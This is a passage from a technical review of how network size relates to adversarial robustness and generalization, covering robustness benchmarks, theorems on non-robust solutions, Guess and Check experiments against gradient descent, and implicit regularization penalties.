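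But none of the tests was an optimized attack. Zimmerli and colleagues list 24 tests:

- four random changes to hue, saturation, contrast or brightness
- eleven geometric masks laid over the image
- three replacement backgrounds
- one set of artistic renditions, such as paintings and sketches
- five severity levels of common corruptions, such as noise and blur

None of them searches for a change that fools a particular model. Zimmerli and colleagues acknowledge this limit and leave it to later work to check whether the trend holds for attacks that use a model's gradients. Their formula describes how well models perform on unusual images, which is a different property from adversarial robustness.

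*Dithering Defense* (Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues, 2026) tested three sizes of a model called DINOv2 against optimized attacks. The models had to retrieve photographs of the same landmark as a query image and were scored out of 100. Each of the three attacks could change each pixel value by up to 3/255. The last column of the table gives the score under one of these attacks when a defense altered the image before it reached the model.

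| Parameters | Ordinary images | Attacked, no defense | Attacked, with defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 million | 84.5 | 0.5 to 0.6 | 72.0 |
| 86 million | 88.2 | 0.5 to 0.9 | 82.8 |
| 300 million | 88.9 | 0.5 to 1.6 | 88.9 |

Without the defense, all three models failed almost completely. Yet DINOv2 was the most robust family in Zimmerli and colleagues' tests, and its 300-million-parameter version had the second-lowest success rate of all 36 models. A model can be robust to masks, blur and noise and still fail against changes designed to fool it.

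Scores this close to zero can't show whether the three models were equally sensitive. The larger ones may have needed somewhat bigger changes before they failed, and a pixel limit well below 3/255 might have revealed a difference.

The defense reduces each color channel to three brightness levels and spreads the rounding errors over neighboring pixels. With it, the largest model scored about as well on attacked images as on ordinary ones. However, the attacks on the larger models did not account for the defense. The smallest model was the only one that Belousov and colleagues tested against attacks that did, and its retrieval score fell from 72.0 to 67.6. Nobody knows yet whether the larger models would keep their advantage under such attacks.

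The same study tested attacks on PaliGemma, a model with about three billion parameters that answers questions about images. Under the strongest attack, its accuracy fell from 95.9% to 71.0% on yes-or-no questions, where guessing would score about 50%, and from 72.7% to 32.4% on questions with numerical answers. Bubeck and Sellke had estimated that a robust ImageNet model would need at least ten billion parameters, so PaliGemma is somewhat smaller than their estimate. Even if the model were larger, its loss of accuracy would not test their law, which gives only the minimum size needed for robustness.

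### What else changes with size

Whether larger networks appear more robust can depend on the strength of the attack. Mądry and colleagues found that larger, normally trained networks did better against a weak one-step attack. Like the trend in Zimmerli and colleagues' tests, this result is weak evidence of how size affects robustness to stronger attacks.

Training data is harder to separate from model size. In Zimmerli and colleagues' collection, model size and dataset size correlate at 0.59. When they fitted both together, a tenfold increase in parameters lowered the success rate by 12.5 points, while a tenfold increase in data lowered it by only 0.5. When they fitted data alone, the same increase in data lowered it by 3.2 points. The joint fit accounts for the number of training images but not for their quality, the architecture or the training method.

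Those factors can matter as much as size. Four models with about 428 million parameters had average attack success rates between 18.5% and 27.1%, depending on their training data. The formula predicts a rate of about 30% for Swinv2-L, which has 198 million parameters, but its actual rate was 16.8%. That difference is as large as the reduction the formula predicts from having ten times as many parameters.

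Training on the relevant kind of change can have an even larger effect. Two of the geometric masks had success rates of 38.7% and 46.8% against ResNet50. After Zimmerli and colleagues trained the same network on images with other masks, both rates were below 16%, with no added parameters. The protection carried over to new shapes but not to new color schemes.

Larger image models also often take larger images. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, shrank the same high-resolution images to several sizes and trained various architectures on them. Models trained at higher resolution could be fooled by smaller distortions. In Zimmerli and colleagues' collection, one SigLIP model has 203 million parameters and takes images 224 pixels wide, while another has 878 million and takes images 384 pixels wide. An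 optimized attack on both would not separate the effect of parameter count from that of resolution. With the same limit on the change to each pixel, the Euclidean length of the total change could also be about 1.7 times as large (384/224) in the larger image.

Differences in compute also complicate the comparison, because training a model with ten times as many parameters on the same images takes roughly ten times as much computation. Attackers can use more compute too, which has mattered a great deal for language models.

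### Language models

According to Zimmerli and colleagues' summary, *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe et al., 2025) reported that larger language models usually perform better but are not consistently harder to attack. At a fixed model size, attackers gained more from additional compute than defenders did. Larger models made better use of compute spent on defense, so defenders might eventually gain the advantage if models keep growing.

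Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, make a stronger claim about in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt without changing its weights. They studied a one-layer transformer with a simplified, linear form of attention. If the distribution of tasks can shift by a distance ρ, their bound on the worst-case loss is

ordinary loss + C₁ρ√(d/m) + C₂ρ²/√N,

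plus a small term that shrinks with N. Here d is the number of input dimensions, N is the number of examples in the prompt, and m is the length of the vectors inside each attention head. For a fixed tolerable increase in loss, the largest safe shift grows at least in proportion to √m, so a model with heads four times as large could withstand twice the shift.

The factor √(d/m) comes from an assumption about how sensitivity depends on m. The trained model in the proof makes the same predictions as ridge regression (linear regression with a penalty on large weights), whose formula does not contain m. The theorem therefore assumes, but does not prove, that larger heads make a model less sensitive.

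Zhang and colleagues also tested 21 language models with up to 7 billion parameters. They reversed some of the labels in the prompt's examples and recorded the largest share of reversed labels at which accuracy stayed above 70%. In the Qwen2.5 family with eight examples, this share rose from 0.44 to 0.51 to 0.59 as the models grew from 0.5 to 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, but with four examples it fell from 0.60 at 3 billion to 0.57 at 7 billion. In the Cerebras family, it fell from 0.30 at 590 million parameters to 0.20 at 1.3 billion.

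This measure mixes robustness with ability. A model that scores below 70% accuracy even with correct labels gets about zero by definition, and across the 21 models the measure's correlation with ordinary accuracy was 0.90. Scores above 0.5 are especially hard to interpret. They lie outside the range the paper describes, which covers tests with at most half the labels reversed. Also, if most of the labels are wrong, a model that learns from the examples should start giving wrong answers. A high score may therefore mean that the model ignores the examples and relies on prior knowledge, as Zhang and colleagues suspect happened in one of their two tasks.

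### Vulnerability before training

A network can be vulnerable before it is trained. In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) studied two-class convolutional networks with random weights. They proved that, with probability at least 95%, a single gradient step is enough to change the network's decision about a given input. If most of the input's d values are not close to zero, the step's length is 1/√d of the input's length, up to a constant factor. For an ImageNet image with 150,528 values, 1/√d is about 0.26%.

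A random linear function shows where the 1/√d comes from. Suppose an input has d values of about 1, so its length is about √d, and each weight has variance 1/d. The output and the length of the weight vector are then both typically about 1. Moving the input a distance of about 1 against the weight vector, or about 1/√d of the input's length, is enough to change the sign of the output. Daniely and Mehalel show that the gradient of a random convolutional network behaves similarly and stays nearly constant over this distance. Their proof requires a fixed depth, smooth activations instead of ReLU, and layers that don't widen too quickly. Earlier proofs cover fully connected networks, and the most recent of these makes no assumption about width, so adding units does not remove the sensitivity.

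This is consistent with the result on in-context learning, because the two theorems concern different risks. Zhang and colleagues bound the expected loss of a trained model when the distribution of tasks shifts, whereas Daniely and Mehalel consider a tiny change to one input of an untrained network. A model could tolerate large shifts in its tasks and still misclassify an image after an invisible change.

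Random weights cannot fully explain why trained networks are vulnerable, because training changes the weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) proposes that trained networks represent more features than they have units, so an attacker can disturb one feature through many others. The paper does not compare models of different sizes.

### Training can miss a robust solution

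Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, proved that training can lead to a vulnerable network even when a robust one fits the same data. A simplified case from their paper shows how the two networks differ. Suppose we have 10,000 training inputs with 10,000 coordinates each. Input i has the value 100 in coordinate i and 0 everywhere else. Half the inputs have the label 1 and half have −1. Both networks have one hidden unit for each example, and the unit's output weight equals that example's label. If z is the value of the matching coordinate, the unit computes

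- ReLU(0.02z − 1) in the robust network
- ReLU(0.01z) in the vulnerable network.

In both networks, each unit outputs 1 for its own example and 0 for the others, so both networks fit every label exactly. In the robust network, a unit stays inactive until its coordinate exceeds 50. A perturbation must therefore have length at least 50, half the length of the input, to change the label of a training input.

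In the vulnerable network, the units for all the other examples are exactly at their thresholds. If an attacker takes an input with label 1 and adds 0.04 to each of the 5,000 coordinates that belong to examples with label −1, the units for those examples each output 0.0004. Together they subtract 2, so the network's output falls from 1 to −1. The change to the input has a length of only about 2.8.

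Implicit regularization favors the vulnerable network because its weights are smaller. As with linear classifiers, training on the usual classification loss pushes toward a large margin with small weights, though for ReLU networks the theory guarantees only a stationary point of the margin-maximization problem. The robust network needs a bias of −1 in every unit, which increases its sum of squared weights. If we rescale each unit's weights to minimize this sum without changing the function, it is still about 100 times as large in the robust network as in the vulnerable one.

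The Lipschitz constant would rank these two networks in the wrong order, because it is 2 for the robust network and 1 for the vulnerable one. The robust network reaches a slope of 2 only where all 10,000 coordinates exceed 50, which is more than 5,000 from the origin. For inputs no farther from the origin than the training examples, its slope is at most about 0.035, while the vulnerable network's slope can still reach 1.

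The general theorem covers two-layer ReLU networks of any width. It assumes that the training inputs have length √d, where d is the number of coordinates, that they are nearly at right angles to one another, and that neither label is rare. Vardi and colleagues add up the training inputs, each multiplied by its label. Moving any training example with label 1 against the direction of this sum changes the network's decision, as does moving any example with label −1 along it. The length of the change is at most of order √(d/m) for m examples, whereas a robust network that fits the data can withstand changes of order √d.

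The proof relies on the fact that, at these stationary points, the weights into each hidden unit are a weighted sum of the training inputs, and the same coefficients determine the unit's bias. For an example with label 1, moving against the chosen direction never increases the output of a unit with a positive output weight, and it raises the input to every unit with a negative output weight. Some of the units with negative output weights may be inactive at first, but their biases are too small to keep them far below their thresholds. A short move brings them all up to the threshold, and another short move makes them subtract at least 2 from the network's output.

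The theorem limits the number of examples to order √d, where d is the number of input coordinates. For random inputs with 10,000 coordinates, that is about 100 examples, before constants and logarithms. Experiments by Vardi and colleagues, with up to 1,000 coordinates and up to d^1.5 randomly labeled examples, suggest that the effect extends further. In every case, a single change much shorter than √d altered the network's decision on all the examples with nearly the smallest margin, which made up at least 92% of the data.

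Vardi and colleagues also varied the number of hidden units from 100 to 8,000, with as many examples as coordinates. The length of the change needed was almost the same at every width. The widest networks had more than enough units to give each example its own, as in the robust construction, but training did not find that solution. They trained until the loss was below 10⁻³⁰, much longer than usual, so networks trained for less time may be farther from the stationary points that the theorem describes.

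Random labels have no pattern to learn, so these experiments can't show whether the vulnerable networks would do well on new data. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei et al., 2023) addresses this with clustered data. It proves that gradient flow leads two-layer ReLU networks to solutions that generalize well but are vulnerable to small changes to their inputs, even though robust networks that fit the data exist. This holds even when the network has many more parameters than training examples, so the implicit regularization that prevents harmful overfitting can also lead training away from robust solutions.

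## From 2022: whether gradient descent or the architecture selects solutions that generalize

Chiang, Ni and colleagues, in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2022), trained small image classifiers without gradient descent. Their simplest method, Guess and Check, repeatedly draws all the weights at random until the network classifies every training image correctly. The resulting networks did about as well on new images as networks trained with stochastic gradient descent. Nothing in this procedure favors small norms or flat minima, so Chiang and colleagues concluded that networks can generalize without the implicit bias of gradient descent.

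Chiang and colleagues proposed the volume hypothesis: among the weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalize well occupy most of the volume, so almost any method that fits the data will find one. The opposing view is that typical fits generalize worse, and that gradient descent reaches better ones because of the path it takes, for example by growing large singular values first. Both sides agree that some solutions fit the training data but generalize badly. In the slides for a talk, *Loss landscape is all you need*, Chiang and colleagues note that their network could classify every training image correctly and still get 10,000 test images wrong. The two sides disagree about how rare such solutions are, and whether gradient descent does more than pick a fit at random.

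### Why random weights favor simple functions

Many weight settings can give the same function, and some functions have far more settings than others. Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis, in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018), call the rule that assigns a function to each setting the parameter-function map. A tiny network shows how uneven this map can be. Let

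f(x) = a₁·ReLU(b₁x) + a₂·ReLU(b₂x),

where each of the four weights is −1, 0 or 1. There are 81 settings but only 13 functions. Twenty-nine settings give a function that is zero everywhere, ten give ReLU(x), two give |x|, and only one gives 2·ReLU(x). ReLU(x) has ten because it needs only one unit, and there are five ways to make the other unit contribute nothing.

Now suppose there is one training example, x = 1 with y = 1. Fourteen settings fit it. Ten give ReLU(x), two give |x| and two give x, so Guess and Check returns ReLU(x) 71% of the time. By most standards f(x) = x is the simplest of the three functions, but this network needs two units to compute it, so simplicity depends on the architecture.

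Valle-Pérez and colleagues argued that real networks have the same kind of bias, with a function's probability falling roughly exponentially as its description gets longer. Their argument draws on algorithmic information theory, which predicts the form of the bias if a map is biased but does not prove that it is, so the case for neural networks also depends on sampling. According to Pakman and colleagues, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) found an approximately exponential decline for random networks, but a weaker bias and worse generalization in a "chaotic" regime, where small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer. This links high sensitivity to a weaker preference for simple functions but does not show that one caused the other.

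A bias in random networks explains trained networks only if training favors roughly the same functions. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues tested this in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020). They estimated how often stochastic gradient descent found each of many functions after fitting the training data, and how probable each function was among random networks that fit the same data. The two probabilities correlated strongly, so they concluded that gradient descent is not the main source of the bias, although it causes smaller differences. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, object that the comparison relies on an approximation that requires infinite width.

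### How many examples a random fit needs

Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, proved that Guess and Check generalizes if the correct function is probable enough under random weights. Suppose a single draw gives exactly that function with probability q, and we list the random networks before seeing any data. The correct function first appears after about 1/q draws on average. It fits every training set, so Guess and Check stops there or earlier, and the network it returns is one of roughly 1/q candidates.

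A candidate with an error rate of at least ε fits n independent examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is less than e^(−εn). The probability that any of the 1/q candidates is this bad and still fits is at most (1/q)·e^(−εn). To keep it below δ, we need about

n = [ln(1/q) + ln(1/δ)] / ε

examples. The exact theorem has 3·ln(2/δ) in place of ln(1/δ), mainly because the number of draws is itself random. The parameter count p does not appear.

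For q = 2⁻¹⁰⁰, an error of 10% and δ = 0.05, the theorem requires about 800 examples. Squaring q, to 2⁻²⁰⁰, raises this only to about 1,500. If we counted every setting of a network with a million 8-bit weights as a candidate, we would need about 55 million. The theorem also gives a version of the volume hypothesis. With q = 2⁻¹⁰⁰, for almost every training set of 2,000 examples, fewer than one in a billion of the weight settings that fit the set have an error of 10% or more. The reasoning resembles the earlier PAC-Bayes bounds, with the distribution of random weights as the distribution chosen in advance.

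Network size can still matter through q. To limit this effect, Buzaglo and colleagues assume that a narrow "teacher" network produces all the labels, and that every weight takes one of a fixed number of values, including zero. A wider network computes the teacher's function if some of its units copy the teacher's units and all the others have an output weight of zero, whatever their input weights are.

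Suppose the teacher has 5 hidden units, the wider network has 1,000, and both have 100 inputs and no biases. Copying the teacher fixes 500 input weights and all 1,000 output weights, or 1,500 of the wider network's 101,000 weights. With 16 possible values per weight, q is at least 16⁻¹⁵⁰⁰, and about 42,000 examples are enough for the same error and δ. Counting every weight would give 2.8 million. Doubling the width doubles the parameter count but raises the number of examples needed only to about 69,000.

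Extra width is a greater disadvantage in deeper networks because each copied unit must also give zero weight to the surplus units in the previous layer. Giving every unit its own scaling weight, as batch normalization does, reduces this disadvantage because setting that one weight to zero switches off the whole unit.

The assumption of a perfect narrow teacher is hard to check. No known network classifies even MNIST without error, and nobody knows whether a network with one eighth as many channels per layer as ResNet18, and about 241,000 parameters, could label ImageNet images perfectly. Buzaglo and colleagues calculated that if one could, their bound would match a 30% error rate for ResNet18 on ImageNet.

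### Guess and Check on up to 32 images

Guess and Check works only on very small training sets. If every labeling were equally likely, a guess would fit 32 images from two classes about once in 4.3 billion tries. Chiang and colleagues therefore used between 2 and 32 images from two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10. They used versions of LeNet, an early convolutional network, that had more than 10,000 parameters, and drew each weight uniformly between −1 and 1.

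They compared networks in groups with similar training losses, after rescaling the weights so that large scores alone could not lower the loss. Within these groups, Guess and Check was about as accurate as stochastic gradient descent, and both were more accurate at lower losses. But Guess and Check mostly found networks with higher losses, and according to the slides, gradient descent would look much better without the grouping. After rescaling, a low loss means a large margin, so the grouping removes any advantage that gradient descent gains by finding larger margins. The comparison is therefore poor evidence about typical fits, which are the subject of the volume hypothesis.

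For larger datasets, Chiang and colleagues used two other gradient-free methods. Pattern Search changes one weight at a time, and a random greedy search looks near the best solution so far. Both found networks that generalized about as well as those trained by gradient descent. These methods improve a network gradually, so they don't sample typical fits either, and Chiang and colleagues note that the experiments don't directly support the volume hypothesis.

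### How the starting weights changed the comparison

Peleg and Hein found that gradient descent had been at a disadvantage. Starting weights between −1 and 1 produce large scores, and the usual loss has almost no gradient once the correct score is far ahead. The gradient is 27% of its maximum when the correct score leads by 1, but only about two billionths of it when the lead is 20. Training practically stops once the network fits the data, even if some images are still close to the decision boundary.

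Peleg and Hein trained 2,000 LeNets on 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With Chiang and colleagues' starting weights, stochastic gradient descent reached an average test accuracy of 83.6%, compared with 82.8% for Guess and Check. With better-scaled starting weights, gradient descent reached 96.3%. Rescaling cannot help Guess and Check, because multiplying all the weights in a ReLU layer by a positive constant does not change the network's predictions.

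They also started gradient descent from networks that Guess and Check had found. Although these networks already classified every training image correctly, further training improved their test accuracy in almost every case. Solutions with higher test accuracy therefore existed, but random draws rarely found them.

Chiang and colleagues reported that Guess and Check improves with width, but the result depends on how we rescale the loss. They divided the scores by the product of the layers' Frobenius norms. That norm tends to grow with the size of a matrix, even if the matrix does not stretch its inputs more. An identity matrix has a spectral norm of 1 at any size, but its Frobenius norm is 10 at 100 × 100 and 20 at 400 × 400. Peleg and Hein instead divided the scores by the largest input gradient found on the training and test images. Among networks with similar losses, wider ones were more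 accurate under the original rescaling but less accurate under the new one.

Peleg and Hein therefore based their main conclusions on the average accuracy of all fits, which needs no rescaling. They tested LeNets, fully connected networks and small ResNets on up to 32 images from MNIST and 24 from CIFAR-10. As width increased, average accuracy rose with stochastic gradient descent but stayed about the same with Guess and Check, apart from a slight gain among the narrower LeNets on CIFAR-10. The probability that a guess fit the data did not change with width. Greater depth always lowered accuracy with Guess and Check, and either lowered it or left it unchanged with gradient descent.

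They attribute the benefit of width to gradient descent and the harm from depth to the architecture. They do not claim that depth is harmful in general, since deeper networks often do better with more data. They also found that width is not strictly necessary for good accuracy. Trained on 400 images, the narrowest network found weights that fit the data and generalized well, so good solutions existed at that size, but gradient descent did not find them from a few dozen images.

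### Estimating volumes on larger training sets

Guessing is even harder with ten equally likely classes, since a guess would fit 30 images once in 10³⁰ tries. The Wang–Landau algorithm, from statistical physics, avoids this problem by estimating the volume of weight space that gives each combination of training and test accuracy. It moves through weight space in small random steps and keeps a running estimate for every combination. If a proposed step leads to a combination whose estimate is 1,000 times that of the current combination, the algorithm accepts the step only one time in 1,000. Each visit to a combination raises its estimate, which makes later visits less likely. Once all combinations receive about the same number of visits, the estimates are roughly proportional to the true volumes.

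In *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022), Zhang applied the algorithm to a small fully connected network that classifies points on spirals. Typical fits had very high test accuracy, which increased with depth. In *High-entropy advantage in neural networks' generalizability* (2026), Yang, Zhang and colleagues extended the approach to four tasks, using related methods from molecular simulation. At low training loss, the states with the highest entropy (the logarithm of a volume in weight space) generally performed better on new data than networks trained with stochastic gradient descent.

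This supports the volume hypothesis more strongly than a tie would, but the advantage was larger in narrower networks. As Pakman and colleagues point out, it disappeared in one task when the network was wide enough. The result therefore does not show that volume explains why adding width improves generalization.

### From 30 to 600 training images

Pakman and colleagues noticed that Peleg and Hein had used very few images, whereas Yang and colleagues had used much larger datasets. To test whether this difference could explain the disagreement, they used 30, 300 or 600 training images from all ten classes of MNIST or Fashion-MNIST. They restricted each weight to −1 or 1 to make the volumes countable.

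The base network had one convolutional layer, a hidden layer of 64 units and 75,958 weights. The deeper one had a second convolutional layer and 76,282 weights, and the wider one had 128 hidden units and 151,862 weights. The Wang–Landau runs flipped a few weights at a time and took up to 645 hours. For each case, Pakman and colleagues found the most common test accuracy among the weight settings that fit every training image. Almost all settings drawn at random from this group would have a test accuracy close to that value.

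The table compares these accuracies with those of networks trained by gradient descent. Each cell gives the results for 30, 300 and 600 images, in that order. The last two columns show how many percentage points gradient descent gained over random sampling.

| Dataset and network | Random sampling, accuracy (%) | Gain from full-batch gradient descent | Gain from stochastic gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
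| MNIST, base | 28.5, 66.6, 75.0 | 30.2, 16.6, 13.5 | 27.4, 11.7, 6.7 |
| MNIST, deeper | 29.5, 70.5, 72.9 | 25.7, 8.3, 12.6 | 16.7, 6.5, 7.1 |
| MNIST, wider | 30.9, 68.7, 77.1 | 28.6, 15.4, 11.9 | 27.1, 14.9, 10.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 31.7, 62.1, 67.3 | 27.1, 14.4, 9.1 | 24.6, 7.3, 8.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 32.4, 61.5, 65.6 | 21.2, 11.3, 5.4 | 17.5, 6.1, 6.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 33.4, 62.0, 68.1 | 27.8, 15.5, 11.5 | 25.6, 14.9, 11.7 |

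With 30 MNIST images, the base network reached 28.5% accuracy under random sampling and 58.7% under full-batch gradient descent. With 600 images, it reached 75.0% and 88.5%. From 30 to 300 images, the gap shrank in all twelve comparisons. From 300 to 600, it shrank in eight and grew in four. In those four, gradient descent's lead grew for both the full-batch and stochastic versions with the deeper network on MNIST, and for the stochastic version with the base and deeper networks on Fashion-MNIST. Three of the four increases were only about one point, and the trained networks' accuracies often varied by several points between runs, so the increases may be noise.

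Pakman and colleagues conclude that gradient descent matters most when data are scarce, and that the architecture matters more as the dataset grows. The accuracy gap between gradient descent and random sampling does shrink with more data, but partly because both methods get closer to 100%. The relative gap in error rates widened on MNIST, where random sampling with the base network made 1.7 times as many errors as full-batch gradient descent with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio for the same network fell from 1.7 to 1.4.

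Random sampling never caught up either, and was still between 5.4 and 13.5 points behind with 600 images. These experiments therefore don't cover the conditions in which Yang and colleagues found that typical fits can do better. Networks with binary weights may also behave differently from ordinary ones, and both versions of gradient descent used Adam with a method designed for binary weights.

The results for width and depth also differ from Peleg and Hein's. Doubling the width of the hidden layer improved random sampling in five of six cases, by 0.8 to 2.4 points, and made almost no difference in the sixth. Adding a second convolutional layer improved it in three cases and worsened it in three. Full-batch gradient descent was more accurate than the stochastic version in 16 of 18 cases, so noise from small batches cannot account for gradient descent's advantage over random sampling.

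Pakman and colleagues also question whether volume explains generalization at all, because whether a solution generalizes depends on the correct labels for new data as well as on the training set. In the four-weight network, 71% of the weight settings that fit the training example are right if the correct function is ReLU(x), but only 14% are right if it is |x|, even though the volumes are the same in both cases. Pakman and colleagues therefore treat the volume hypothesis as a consequence of simplicity bias, which we can define without knowing the correct function. Fan and colleagues use the term "volume hypothesis" differently and test it by measuring the volumes of individual minima, but they point out that small minima can still account for most of the volume if there are enough of them.

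### Theorems for width and depth

In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues (2025) proved that Guess and Check generalizes worse in matrix factorization as width increases, and better as depth (the number of factors) increases. Their analysis covers factorizations with linear and nonlinear activations. They say the width result is, to their knowledge, the first canonical case in which Guess and Check is provably worse than gradient descent.

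A small matrix completion problem shows why width and depth could have opposite effects. Suppose three entries of a 2 × 2 matrix are known to be 1 and the fourth is x:

W = [x, 1; 1, 1].

If the correct matrix has rank 1, x must be 1. Let W be the product of a 2 × k matrix and a k × 2 matrix, divided by √k, with weights drawn from a standard normal distribution. Each entry of W is a sum of k random terms, so when k is very large, the four entries behave like independent normal variables, and fitting three of them gives almost no information about the fourth. Guess and Check therefore picks x at random, with mean 0 and variance 1, and its expected squared error is 2. Always answering 0 would give an error of 1. Gradient descent from small weights would bring x close to 1.

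If we keep the width at 2 and multiply more random 2 × 2 matrices, each additional factor on average roughly halves the ratio of the smaller singular value to the larger one. With ten factors the ratio is typically around 1 in 1,000, so almost all products are close to rank 1. The products that fit the three known entries then usually have x close to 1.

Depth helps here only because the correct matrix has rank 1. If the missing entry were −1, Guess and Check would still put x close to 1 in a deep product, and its squared error would be about 4, compared with 2 in a wide one. The theorems therefore do not imply that depth helps Guess and Check on every problem. The depth result agrees with Zhang's spiral experiment but not with Peleg and Hein's image classifiers, where the correct labels need not match those that deep random networks tend to produce. The width result is consistent with Yang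 and colleagues' observation that the advantage faded in wide networks, but not with the small gains from width that Pakman and colleagues measured.

### What random fits could reveal about sensitivity

Comparing trained networks with random fits could also help explain why large trained networks are not especially sensitive. If typical random fits were as insensitive as trained networks, the architecture would be enough to explain the insensitivity, and the choice of optimizer should hardly matter. If they were much more sensitive, the explanation would have to involve gradient descent. Either explanation would count as implicit regularization in the broad sense used here, but only the second would support explanations based on the path of training, such as Gamba and colleagues' proposal that wide networks stay smooth because their weights move less.

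The experiments so far do not answer this question, because they mainly compared accuracy on ordinary test images, and two networks with the same accuracy can have very different sensitivity. A fair comparison would also have to correct for the scale of the random weights, which changes sensitivity but not predictions.

Peleg and Hein came closest to such a comparison by dividing each network's scores by its largest input gradient on the data. A larger scaled margin means that the network separates the classes by more for a given steepness. With 16 training images, this margin grew strongly with width under gradient descent but only slightly under Guess and Check. It shrank with depth under both. In these small networks, gradient descent therefore seems to explain most of the relative smoothness that comes with width, and the architecture the effect of depth. The largest gradient on the data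 is only a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. Nobody has shown that the pattern holds for larger training sets.

The same results bear on Novak and colleagues' conjecture that large networks end up smoother because they can fit the data in more ways. As width increased, the share of weight settings that fit the data did not grow, and the scaled margin of randomly sampled settings that fit grew little. But all of Peleg and Hein's networks were overparameterized, and the conjecture is mainly about how such networks differ from ones that can barely fit their data.

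*The Grokked Illusion* (2026) reports that high-entropy networks trained on modular arithmetic kept about 95% accuracy on the original task after memorizing additional noisy data, while networks trained with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, fell to about 75%. This shows robustness to memorizing noisy data, not to changes in the input. The high-entropy networks also had weight matrices with a higher effective rank, so the solutions that occupy the most volume do not always have the lowest rank.

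Guess and Check could also help explain adversarial examples. Chiang and colleagues compared two decision boundaries, one with more than 10,000 times the volume of the other, and asked whether such differences in volume make image classifiers vulnerable however they are trained. Vardi and colleagues' theorem instead attributes vulnerability in two-layer networks to the solutions that gradient methods tend to find. Comparing the smallest change that fools networks found by Guess and Check with the smallest that fools trained networks on the same data would help separate the two explanations.

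## Up to 2026: attempts to measure implicit regularization, and why depth resists them

To measure implicit regularization, we look for a penalty R such that minimizing the loss plus R gives the same weights that training reaches without R. We have to work out R from the trained weights, whereas in explicit regularization researchers choose the penalty before training. Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, derived such a penalty for the effect of gradient descent's finite step size.

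### The penalty implied by the step size

Gradient flow changes direction continuously as the slope of the loss changes, while gradient descent keeps the same direction for a whole step. Barrett and Dherin showed that a step of size h ends closer to the path of gradient flow on a modified loss,

E + (h/4) × ‖∇E‖²,

where E is the original loss and ∇E is its gradient with respect to the weights. For example, let E = ½w² and start from w = 1 with h = 0.1. One step of gradient descent leads to 0.9. Gradient flow on E reaches about 0.9048 in the same time, and gradient flow on the modified loss reaches about 0.9003.

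The difference arises because gradient flow follows a curved path. To second order in h, the curve adds (h²/2)·H∇E to the straight step, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss E. Gradient descent leaves this term out. Since H∇E is half the gradient of ‖∇E‖², leaving it out has the same effect as also moving downhill on the penalty.

The penalty is zero wherever the gradient is zero, so every exact fit remains a minimum, but the penalty can change which exact fit training reaches. In the one-unit network a·ReLU(bx) with one training example x = 1, y = 6, gradient flow keeps a² − b² constant, while each step of gradient descent multiplies this difference by 1 − h²r², where r = 6 − ab is the remaining error. With h = 0.1 and r = 2, the difference shrinks by 4%. A smaller difference means a flatter minimum, but the slope ab ends at 6 in any case, so the step size in this example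 affects sharpness but not sensitivity.

Barrett and Dherin trained MNIST networks with 50 to 1,600 units per layer at seven step sizes. Among networks that fit the training data exactly, larger steps and larger networks gave smaller mean squared gradients and higher test accuracy. A ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 with an explicit version of the penalty had more than 12% higher test accuracy. This second result is more direct evidence that the penalty helps, because changing the step size also changes other aspects of training.

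They also predict that this regularization becomes stronger as networks grow, because they write its coefficient as hp/4, where p is the parameter count. But they multiply this coefficient by the mean squared gradient, which is the total divided by p, so p cancels and the coefficient on the total squared gradient is h/4 at any network size. Adding parameters can still change the gradients, but the formula does not explain why larger networks would generalize better.

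The penalty also depends on the optimizer. *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021) extended the analysis to training on small batches. *On the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2023) found that the corresponding term for Adam typically hinders the reduction of the sum of the absolute values of the gradients instead of penalizing that sum.

### Geometric complexity

*Why neural networks find simple solutions* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2022) connected the penalty on weight gradients to input sensitivity. It defined geometric complexity as the squared Frobenius norm of the Jacobian of the raw scores, averaged over the training data. For a linear model, this equals the sum of squared weights. Khromov and Singh describe geometric complexity as equivalent to the average Jacobian norm, so it does not measure worst-case sensitivity.

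Dherin and colleagues proved that, for a network with L layers,

‖∇ₓf‖² ≤ ‖∇_θf‖² / (T₁² + … + T_L²).

The left side is the squared input gradient, and the numerator on the right is the squared weight gradient. Each T increases with the size of the signal entering its layer and decreases with the layer's spectral norm and the sensitivity of the layers before it. In the one-unit network with a = 2, b = 3 and x = 1, the numerator is 18 (including the biases) and the squared T terms sum to 0.5, so the bound is 36, which equals the square of the slope. The bound is also 36 for a = 0.02 and b = 300, where Gamba and colleagues' inequality, which uses only the first layer, was extremely loose.

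But the T terms change during training, so smaller weight gradients guarantee lower sensitivity only if the sum of the squared T terms does not shrink just as quickly.

In ResNet18 experiments on CIFAR-10, larger step sizes and smaller batches both led to lower geometric complexity and higher test accuracy, although every network reached zero training loss. Weight decay, penalties on spectral norms and penalties on the loss gradient also lowered geometric complexity. Geometric complexity is therefore a useful measure of the result of training, but a low value is not enough to identify which mechanism caused it.

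### Estimating a penalty from trained weights

Rudoler and colleagues developed a method for estimating penalties that nobody has derived mathematically:

1. Train a network, and assume that its final weights minimize the training loss plus an unknown penalty R.
2. Compute the gradient of the training loss at those weights. If the assumption is correct, the gradient of R must cancel it, so −∇E = ∇R.
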